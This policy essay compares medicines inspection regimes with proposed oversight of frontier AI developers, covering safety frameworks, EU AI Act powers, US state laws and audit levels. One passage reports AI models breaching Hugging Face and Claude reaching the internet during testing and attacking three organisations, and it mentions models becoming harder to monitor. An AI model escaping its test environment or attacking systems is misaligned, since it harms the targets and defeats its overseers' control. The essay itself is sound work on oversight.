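# Inspecting AI developers: how to design an inspection regime using the practice of medicines inspectorates

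## How medicines inspectorates work and why they are compared with AI oversight

A medicines inspectorate is a public body, or part of one, whose staff visit drug companies to check that the companies make, test and monitor their products as the law requires. Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) often refer to drug regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) recounts how academics, companies and campaign groups have proposed licensing the most advanced AI models in the manner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Those proposals mostly draw on the FDA's power to keep an unapproved product off the market. The FDA also inspects companies, which is a different activity.

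Between 13 January and 7 February 2025, FDA investigators inspected the New Jersey site of Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic (semaglutide). They wanted to know what the company did with reports that patients had been harmed. US rules give a company 15 calendar days to pass on to the FDA any report of harm that is both serious and unexpected. The investigators read Novo Nordisk's written procedures for doing this, then checked how staff had handled individual cases.

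*Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), the FDA's warning letter, describes the cases. Company staff had rejected a report of a man's death because it had no patient identifier, but the investigators found one in the source documents. A consumer's report of suicidal thoughts reached the company on 9 December 2024 and entered "medical review" a week later. It was still there when the investigators found it and stayed there until 3 February, although the company's own procedure called for most such reviews to finish by day ten. The company had also rejected a report of a disabling stroke because the consumer did not think the drug had caused it, but the US definition covers any harm associated with a drug's use, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it.

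Novo Nordisk had already found that last problem itself. It opened an internal investigation in April 2024, traced the fault partly to the wording of its procedure, and closed the investigation in December. When the investigators arrived, the wording was still in the procedure, and nobody had confirmed that the missing reports had gone to the FDA. Some reports were more than 800 days late, according to the inspection report covered in BioSpace's *Novo hit with FDA warning letter for unreported Ozempic safety signals* (2026). The company sent eight written replies over the following year, but the FDA judged that they lacked the detail to show the fixes would work.

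Novo Nordisk correctly said that the FDA's warning letter draws no conclusions about the quality or safety of its products (Reuters, *Novo Nordisk receives FDA warning regarding US inspection in 2025*, 2026). The investigators had examined how the company detects harm, and that process can be faulty even when the drug itself is fine.

### Inspection, audit, evaluation and approval

The FDA's *Inspection Basics* defines an inspection as a "careful, critical, official onsite examination of a facility" to determine whether it complies with federal law. Other inspectorates no longer require a site visit. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), for example, can carry out a whole inspection through documents and video interviews, according to its *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*. Both kinds of examination are inspections because the inspectors have the authority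 to demand access to the company's processes, records, staff and systems.

An audit may examine the same things as an inspection, using the same methods, but an outside firm or an internal team does the work, and the company being examined usually hires or employs them. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can or will do, such as whether it gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. The closest equivalent in medicine is a laboratory test or clinical trial. Evaluators can do their job properly without learning whether the company acted on the result.

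Pre-market approval also differs from inspection. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take it. This gives the regulator a veto over the product, whereas inspectors find out what a company is doing, and any penalty comes afterwards under other powers.

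In practice, regulators combine these activities. The FDA carries out inspections for about 20% of applications, according to its guidance on the types of inspection. It also makes surveillance visits to check on products already on the market, and for-cause visits when it suspects a problem. But the activities still have different purposes, and much of the argument over an "FDA for AI" is about the veto.

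### Three kinds of medicines inspection, and who carries them out

The most familiar kind of inspection checks whether factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules for making medicines to a consistent quality. A second kind checks clinical trials against the rules known as good clinical practice. The third, pharmacovigilance inspection, examines how a company meets its duty to collect, assess and act on reports of harm from its medicines once they are on sale. The Novo Nordisk visit was of this third kind, although the FDA uses a different name for it.

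A single federal agency, the FDA, carries out inspections in the United States. The MHRA does so in the United Kingdom, and has run pharmacovigilance inspections under statute since 2003. Its teams of one to four inspectors spend two to five days on site or working remotely.

In the European Union, national authorities carry out inspections and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates them. EMA's scientific committees can also request particular inspections. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that European authorities issued 2,436 certificates of GMP compliance that year, for sites in Europe and abroad, and 17 statements of non-compliance, each of which bars medicines made at the site from sale in the EU. The committees requested only ten pharmacovigilance inspections, because national programmes account for more than 90% of such inspections.

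Inspectorates also have their own association, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). Rogers, in *Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) and the Future of Global Good Manufacturing*, counted 56 member authorities in 2025 and noted that PIC/S performs no inspections itself. It sets common GMP standards, trains inspectors, and works to harmonise inspectorates' own quality systems. The arrangement is not legally binding. In November, PIC/S (2026) announced a revision of the scheme that puts more weight on reliance, meaning that one authority uses another's inspection instead of repeating it.

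### Why pharmacovigilance is the closer model for AI

Factory inspectors have a fixed target, because the licence specifies what the tablet should contain, the process should produce the same tablet every time, and a laboratory can check a sample. Pharmacovigilance inspectors have a less clearly defined target, a system of people, databases, procedures and judgements. Under the MHRA definition, the system's purpose is to monitor the safety of medicines and "detect any change to their risk-benefit balance". The MHRA typically schedules these inspections by system, product or safety study rather than by company, so one inspection may cover several firms that share a system. Each company keeps a master file describing its system. Inspectors ask for the file first, then compare it with what they find in meeting minutes, staff interviews and searches of the safety database.

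AI already has something like that master file. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have begun to write safety frameworks. These set out how the developer assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both created posts or teams to document how they put their assessments of catastrophic risk into practice.

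In a framework of this kind, a developer promises that its staff will test a model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with a threshold, tell the right people if the model crosses it, and add safeguards or hold the model back. At each step, somebody has to notice something, write it down and pass it on in time. Novo Nordisk's system failed at steps like these when one report was wrongly discarded, another got stuck in a queue, and somebody closed a fix before finishing it.

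The comparison is limited because AI safety frameworks deal mostly with harms that have not happened yet, whereas a pharmacovigilance system relies on reports of harm to patients, which a large company receives in great numbers. An inspector at an AI developer would therefore have fewer case files to examine and would spend more time on test results and the decisions people made after reading them.

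### The case for the comparison

The argument for borrowing from medicines regulation starts with companies knowing more than their regulators. A drug company learns of a problem with its product or procedures well before the regulator does, and it may have reasons to keep quiet. AI developers are in the same position. Carpenter and Ezell observe that many hesitate to share information about their proprietary models and have incentives to limit what they disclose.

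Harm is also not always visible from the outside. In 2012 the MHRA carried out a routine pharmacovigilance inspection of the Swiss company Roche. EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* (2012) records that the company identified some 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme that nobody had assessed for possible adverse reactions. They included 15,161 deaths, and nobody knew whether disease or a drug had caused them. Roche later gave a lower total for the reports. Doctors, patients and regulators could not have discovered these unassessed reports by looking at the medicines alone.

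EMA's *European Medicines Agency finalises review of medicines concerned by Roche pharmacovigilance inspection* reports no important new safety concern in any of the medicines, and the European Commission's *Pharma investigations* (2017) reports that the legal case against the company ended without penalty. The affair still seems to have been more than a paperwork problem, since the regulators could give the all-clear only because somebody had finally assessed the missing data. But the outcome does mean that the number of faults inspectors find is a poor measure of the harm they prevent.

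Inspection is also practical because inspectors can check records without being better scientists than the people they inspect. The FDA's investigators did not need to know how semaglutide works to see that a report had sat untouched for seven weeks. An AI inspector could likewise check whether staff ran the promised tests on the released version of the model, when they ran them, and who read the results. This works only if the records exist. Carpenter and Ezell warn that frontier developers' documentation is inconsistent and incomplete, and that details of internal testing may never be written down. Medicines inspections rely heavily on drug companies' legal obligation to keep the relevant files.

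### The case against it

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell give the most careful account of where the comparison fails. Their objections concern approval regulation, which they argue works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, established methods can measure the risk, and drug development and testing are hard to hide. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly or does not yet meet them. Inspection needs only some of these conditions, so each objection has to be considered separately.

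An AI model is harder to define as a product than a medicine is. A molecule stays the same, but anyone with access to an AI model may be able to retrain it slightly or connect it to new software tools, and either change can alter the risk. A regulator with a veto must decide when such a change creates a new product that needs a new approval. An inspector who examines a company's safety system can largely avoid this question, much as the MHRA can cover many medicines by inspecting one system. The question still arises when another firm modifies the model and puts it to use, because that firm may hold the relevant records, and a visit to the original developer would then miss them.

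Deep uncertainty is a more serious problem for the comparison. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a medicine, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do this for AI, because some of the harms may be ones nobody has imagined. They compare AI safety testing with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which left out a severe enough fall in house prices. An inspector can check whether a company did what it undertook to do without estimating the risk. But a company could meet every commitment and still be running the wrong tests, because the standard it is inspected against is subject to the same uncertainty.

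Medicines and AI models also differ in how harm can spread. An abandoned drug threatens almost nobody, but an AI model that a company has trained and never released can still do damage if a thief copies its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Approval at the point of release comes too late to prevent this, whereas inspectors can visit during development and examine security. Pharmacovigilance is a way of learning from harm and then limiting it, by changing a label or withdrawing a batch, but nobody can recall a stolen model. Follow-up, where medicines inspectorates put much of their effort, is therefore worth less when the first failure cannot be undone.

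The objection about observability applies directly to inspection. Drug trials in the United States must be registered with the FDA, so the agency knows they exist. Inspectors can't ask for the test results of an AI model they don't know about, although Carpenter and Ezell think the suppliers of computing power might notice a large training run. Even in medicine, follow-through can be weak. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Closer supervision, as in banking, takes many staff. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

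Some other differences, including the number of firms, concern inspection more than approval. Medicines inspectors learn what is normal by visiting many companies, and the MHRA can present anonymised findings at conferences so that the rest of the industry learns too. With only a handful of frontier developers, inspectors would have little to compare, and readers could probably guess which company an anonymised finding was about. But a small inspectorate could visit all of them often.

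The slow pace of inspection is a harder problem. The EU's programme of routine pharmacovigilance inspections for centrally authorised medicines has a three-year cycle, and the FDA sent Novo Nordisk its warning letter thirteen months after the investigators left. A frontier developer can replace its leading model more than once in that time, so a finding about one model's tests might arrive after the company has stopped offering it. Findings about the system behind the tests should stay relevant for longer, which is another reason to prefer the pharmacovigilance pattern.

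Medicines inspectors also work from a rulebook that regulators have spent decades refining. In September 2026 PIC/S revised its GMP guide to add new text on how manufacturers keep reference samples of their products. AI has no rulebook as settled as this, but the history of drug regulation in the United States suggests that inspection can begin without one. Carpenter and Ezell recount that the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 gave the federal government power to inspect and remove products already on sale, but no power to veto therapeutic drugs. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Regulators learned what to demand partly by watching what went wrong. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could follow a similar path, with regulators learning from lighter rules how to write stricter ones, but they warn that the most severe AI risks, if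 they materialise, may create conditions that are hard to escape.

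## Setting the standard and the legal right to look

A finding is a recorded failure to meet a requirement, so someone has to set the requirements before an inspector visits. At Novo Nordisk, the FDA's investigators could measure delays against two deadlines, one in the company's own procedure and one in US rules. Without those deadlines, they could only have said that the company seemed slow to them.

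Novo Nordisk set its own deadline and could have changed it, but it had no such control over the law, so the FDA could object to the company's procedure where that procedure treated fewer harms as reportable than the law did. Medicines inspectors routinely hold companies both to their own procedures and to the law. An AI inspectorate could hold a developer to its own safety framework, to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or to statute, though each of these standards has a weakness.

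### The developer's own framework

A safety framework gives an inspector specific promises to check, but the company decides how much to promise, and once it expects inspections it has a reason to write vaguely. Suppose a careful developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and to send the results to a named executive within five days. A vaguer developer promises to "assess models regularly for serious risks". Inspectors could fault the careful developer for sending results a day late, while the vaguer one could skip testing a model before release and still argue that it had complied.

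Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found this looseness in the frameworks of early 2025. Meta's framework required safeguards only when a model had every "enabling capability" needed for a threat scenario, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had some of them. The same model could therefore trigger a pause at one company and pass at another. Meta also defined high risk as "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe. An inspector who disagreed with Meta about what counted as "significant" could have argued the point but probably could not have recorded a finding.

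A company can also loosen its framework later. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached, or came close to, a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. Ayobami accepts that competitive pressure makes this understandable, but objects to leaving the decision to the company. Leaving supervision to the company creates the same problem. Google DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council reviewed how the company implemented its framework, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits, despite a public commitment to report such information.

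Developers have revised their frameworks since then, but the incentive remains. It would grow if a law punished developers for breaking promises without setting a minimum for what they must promise.

### The Code of Practice and the statute

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other products can build on. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among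 these risks.

The Code of Practice describes in more detail how a provider can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company not to sign. An advantage of the Code is that a developer cannot rewrite it alone. But under its safety chapter, each signatory is asked to write a framework and define its own tiers of acceptable risk, so the company still sets part of the standard itself.

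The Code is also weak as law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would treat a company that follows the Code as obeying the Act unless someone showed otherwise. Without one, an inspector who finds that a signatory ignored part of the Code has useful evidence, but must still show that the company broke the Act. A company that never signed can meet its duties in another way.

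A statute binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agrees to it, but its requirements are general. The Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, for example, and an inspector would have to argue what is adequate for a company holding a particular model. Legislators often leave such details to technical standards, which may arrive late. The July 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Act's main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in biometrics, until December 2027 or August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready.

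Bank stress tests offer a way to divide the work between regulators and companies. Before the 2008 crisis, banks designed the scenarios for their own tests. Ayobami recounts that after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 the US Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, while banks could still use their own models to project the losses. For AI, the paper proposes that regulators define each risk level by a list of things a model can demonstrably do, and require a specific action at each level. A developer whose model reached level 3 could not deploy it without adequate safeguards. If the developer expected a model to reach level 4 before the next round of tests, it would have to add safeguards or stop developing the model.

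Lists like this soon go out of date. In Ayobami's illustration, a level 2 model could set up and deploy basic cloud infrastructure without step-by-step guidance, which coding agents now do routinely. That is a reason to put the list in guidance, which the regulator can revise quickly, rather than in the statute.

The most workable arrangement is probably close to the one the FDA used at Novo Nordisk. A statute would set a few duties and deadlines, the regulator's guidance would define the risks and the minimum tests, and the developer's own framework would supply the detail and bind the developer. Inspectors could then record one finding when staff broke the framework and another when the framework fell short of the guidance. Requiring the developer to notify the regulator of every change to the framework, with reasons, would make it harder to loosen the framework quietly.

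### What the EU can demand about a model

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. Christoph describes its powers as an escalating sequence. Article 91 lets the Office require documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action.

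*Article 92*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Office evaluate a model only when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The power to investigate systemic risks looks wide enough to allow a routine evaluation of a leading model without suspicion of a breach, though the Office would have to state its purpose and reasons when requesting access.

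The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did. Article 2 allows the Commission to demand access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software sends requests to a model. The Commission can also demand the source code, the model's weights, access to the infrastructure hosting the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access may include every level that the provider's own employees have, and the wording does not rule out more, but the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

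The Commission can specify minimum speed and throughput, so a provider cannot satisfy the rule with a connection too slow for thousands of tests. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluators' work. The Commission can require it to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might train its next model to answer them well.

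The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. The provider can object, giving reasons, if it thinks an expert fails to meet the criteria.

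Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, it can order interim measures even before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This requires a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that holds at first sight, so even this emergency power depends on a clear standard.

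The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act also applies the 3% ceiling to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives 1% for those refusals. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

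### Entering premises and questioning staff

Article 92 and the implementing regulation give officials no right to enter a model developer's premises or make its employees answer questions. They treat access to hosting infrastructure as a technical matter, alongside access to APIs and source code. The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures, but the provider can choose whom to send.

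Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations. The model provisions do not specify the legal basis for such a right. The EU could have followed the precedent of its Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms.

The omission matters because a person sending a written request must already know what to ask for. A request for Novo Nordisk's list of valid reports, for example, would not have turned up the death report that its staff had wrongly rejected. An AI inspector reading test results at a desk in Brussels could likewise miss an engineer's message warning that the test had run on the wrong version of the model.

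The Digital Omnibus does create inspection powers, but for AI systems rather than models. A system is the product a person uses, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component inside it that generates the output. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also makes the underlying model. This would normally include a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for both these powers and those over models.

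For these systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* sets out powers similar to those of a medicines inspector. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records in any medium, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They can seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. If somebody obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

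The Office can use these powers before it opens a formal investigation, so routine inspections are possible. It can also order a company to keep data and documents. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse. Article 101, which covers models, has no such daily penalty.

Once inside, officials would for now mostly be checking compliance with the rules for systems on banned practices and transparency, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. The larger set of high-risk duties comes later. The duty to assess and reduce catastrophic risks falls under the rules for models, which give officials no right of entry.

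Officials might use an inspection of a chatbot to learn about the model behind it. Article 75a restricts the information they collect to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the model rules. But the officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and a developer's lawyers would surely object if questions about the chatbot's labels turned into a search for biological test results. Until a court decides whether this is allowed, an inspectorate would be unwise to rely on it.

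Officials' power of entry is also limited to premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The Omnibus does permit remote inspections of systems, which help officials check records but give them less chance to come across something they did not ask for.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models voluntarily. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model with implications for cybersecurity. Anthropic faced continued pressure to provide access to its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed.

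Two incidents that summer tested the new powers early. OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July.

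The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Writing to so many companies gives the Office a baseline that it would lack if it contacted only those already in trouble. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a tip from an employee may be the best substitute for being on site.

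In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and it later wanted more detail. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. An inspector would ask much the same questions but could then check the answers against the company's files.

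Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This is consistent with the approach set out in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which is to try compliance dialogues first, with formal powers available where dialogue is not sufficient.

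The Act may not cover the incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute this. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

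Medicines law avoids this argument because good clinical practice inspections cover trials of drugs not yet approved for sale. AI regulation needs an equivalent at least as much, because unreleased models can also do harm.

Some campaigners think the Commission should go beyond asking questions. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups observe that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about computing power and test results, and to use evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

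### What US law adds

American states have relied mainly on publication and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Whistleblower protections give employees a way to reveal such a failure.

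SB 53 thus turns a framework that a company writes for itself into a legal standard. This makes the framework's details enforceable, but companies may write less detail as a result. The statute also addresses internal use, which improves on the EU's market-based definition because some dangerous models may never go on sale. But it gives officials no right to enter a developer's offices, search its records or question its staff. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it can meet that requirement without giving the state's staff access.

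New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor can then compare the framework with what staff did, although how useful the comparison is will depend on the auditor's independence and access.

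The federal framework of June 2026 gives the government a way to access leading models before release. It is voluntary on its face, and it concerns the model rather than the company's conduct. Officials could find that a model helps with a cyberattack without learning whether the company's staff had already found this and ignored it.

### Powers compared

Medicines inspectors have had much longer to accumulate powers. US law lets FDA investigators enter drug factories at reasonable times, inspect records and processes, and take samples. They may also copy the safety records that companies must keep on approved drugs. Refusing an inspection is a crime, and if a factory's owner delays, denies or limits one, the law treats drugs made there as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell. The EU's medicines directive lets national inspectors examine the premises, records and pharmacovigilance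 master file of a company that holds a marketing authorisation, or of any contractor that does its pharmacovigilance work.

Powers to question people vary more. FDA investigators routinely interview employees but have no general statutory power to compel answers. In the UK, a person commits an offence by intentionally obstructing a medicines inspector or by failing, without reasonable cause, to give information the inspector reasonably requires.

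| Power | Medicines inspectors | EU: general-purpose AI models | EU: AI systems built on the provider's own model | US: frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Yes | No | Yes, in the EU only | No under SB 53; auditors, not officials, under SB 315 from 2028 |
| See and copy records | Yes, during the visit | The provider supplies what the AI Office requests | Yes, during the visit | Published frameworks and compulsory reports |
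| Interview staff | Yes in practice; UK law penalises withholding information | Dialogue with the provider, with no power to compel employees | Yes, and officials may record the answers | No power to compel under SB 53 |
| Take samples | Yes, for laboratory testing | Access to the model, including weights and source code | Access to the system and explanations of it | Voluntary federal access before release |
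| Penalise obstruction | Criminal penalties; in the US, loss of the right to sell affected drugs | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to 5% of average daily turnover per day, with police help for entry | Up to $1 million for breaches of SB 53's publication and reporting duties |

The EU's power to "sample" a model is arguably stronger than a medicines inspector's power to take a box of tablets, since the Commission can demand the weights and work with the same access as the developer's engineers. But the Commission lacks a way to observe the company. A new EU law could provide one by extending the entry, copying and interview powers of Article 75a to the duties on systemic-risk models. The law would also need to cover models during development and internal use, whether or not the company plans to sell them.

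A right of entry would still apply only within the EU. Medicines regulators make inspection of foreign factories a condition of access to their market, and an AI law could similarly require any developer that sells in the EU to accept visits wherever its safety staff work. A developer that refused would lose access to the EU market. The developer's home government might object to foreign officials examining a technology it considers strategic, so an agreement between inspectorates may be easier to obtain than a direct right of entry.

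The United States needs something more basic, a public body with the right to check the reports made under its public reporting laws. Both jurisdictions should also require developers to create and keep records of the model version that staff tested, the full results, who read them, and the decision that followed.

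## Choosing who does the inspecting

The designer of an inspection regime can choose from government inspectors who visit from time to time, supervisors who stay in constant contact with the developer, outside auditors, and the developer's own internal audit team. Medicines regulation relies on visiting inspectors, although drug companies also run internal audits. Two detailed proposals for AI favour supervisors and outside auditors instead.

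### Visiting inspectors and standing supervisors

Visiting inspectors can see whatever exists at the company while they are there. At Novo Nordisk they found a report still stuck in its queue. Two months later they would have had to work out the delay from old dates in the file. Taxpayers fund the inspectors, or companies pay fees that the regulator sets, so an inspector who finds something serious does not lose a customer. The main weakness is that inspectors are absent between visits, when they know only what the company reports. A company can prepare for a visit and relax afterwards, and an understaffed inspectorate makes fewer visits.

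Standing supervisors would fill those gaps. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills of the research organisation GovAI, takes the idea from banking, where officials review internal documents, interview employees at all levels and can require changes when something worries them. For AI, legislators would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. They would hear about new capabilities before the company announced them and see how its staff were using unreleased models.

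Supervisors would also decide how to respond to what they learned. They might start with informal advice, then delay a release or require changes to a system, and in an extreme case revoke the developer's licence. Wills argues that this discretion gives companies a reason to be open, because an open company can expect lighter supervision. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether supervisors were lenient because a company had been open or because they had come to like its staff. Wills accepts that industry may capture the supervisors, especially when it pays much better than the government. He also warns of arbitrary decisions, a remit that keeps growing, and hackers targeting the supervisors' files.

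In American banking, national banks pay for their supervisor through regular assessments, and frontier developers could do the same.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team examines a company's governance, risk management and controls. It can in principle see everything, and it reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three ways to staff one: with employees, with an outside firm, or with an internal chief auditor who brings in specialists. They prefer the third for its flexibility, since the chief auditor can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and share the rest.

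The team could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round the safeguards. Conclusions about who can approve a release or override a safety committee last longer and cost less to reach. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking frontier developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice encourages such checks by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for them and report the results to the board or its equivalent.

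The company pays for its internal audits, and its board can ignore the findings without anyone outside knowing. When the FDA arrived at Novo Nordisk, the company had opened its own investigation nine months earlier but still had not confirmed that the missing reports had gone out. An AI inspectorate would therefore want to know what internal auditors had found, but demanding their reports could make them write less frankly. For this reason, the FDA has long had a policy of not routinely asking for companies' internal audit reports. AI inspectors could instead ask for proof that the audits took place and that managers acted on them, and demand the full reports only when investigating an incident.

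### Outside auditors and what they can conclude

Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, so someone will soon have to decide what an audit of a frontier developer involves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to define one. It describes an outside auditor who verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing a chatbot through its public interface would not count as an audit.

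The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It applies to developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly to those that keep their models' weights private.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one part correctly can still misjudge the overall risk. The main chatbot may be well protected while staff use an internal research model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The company may connect a chatbot to a new software tool a week after an auditor tests it. Or it may guard its public interface closely but leave the servers that hold the model's weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without the interface's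 protections. A lead auditor should therefore look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Checking hardware matters partly because computing power that the company cannot account for may indicate an undisclosed training run.

Not every audit can go this deep, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in the auditor's conclusion. The costs below are the proposal's loose estimates.

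| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests and the company's documents revealed no glaring problem in one system | Staff may not follow the documents; the company may have other systems or be hiding something |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said it did | Faults outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
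| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The findings about the company as a whole are very likely true, and it has hidden no major training run | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

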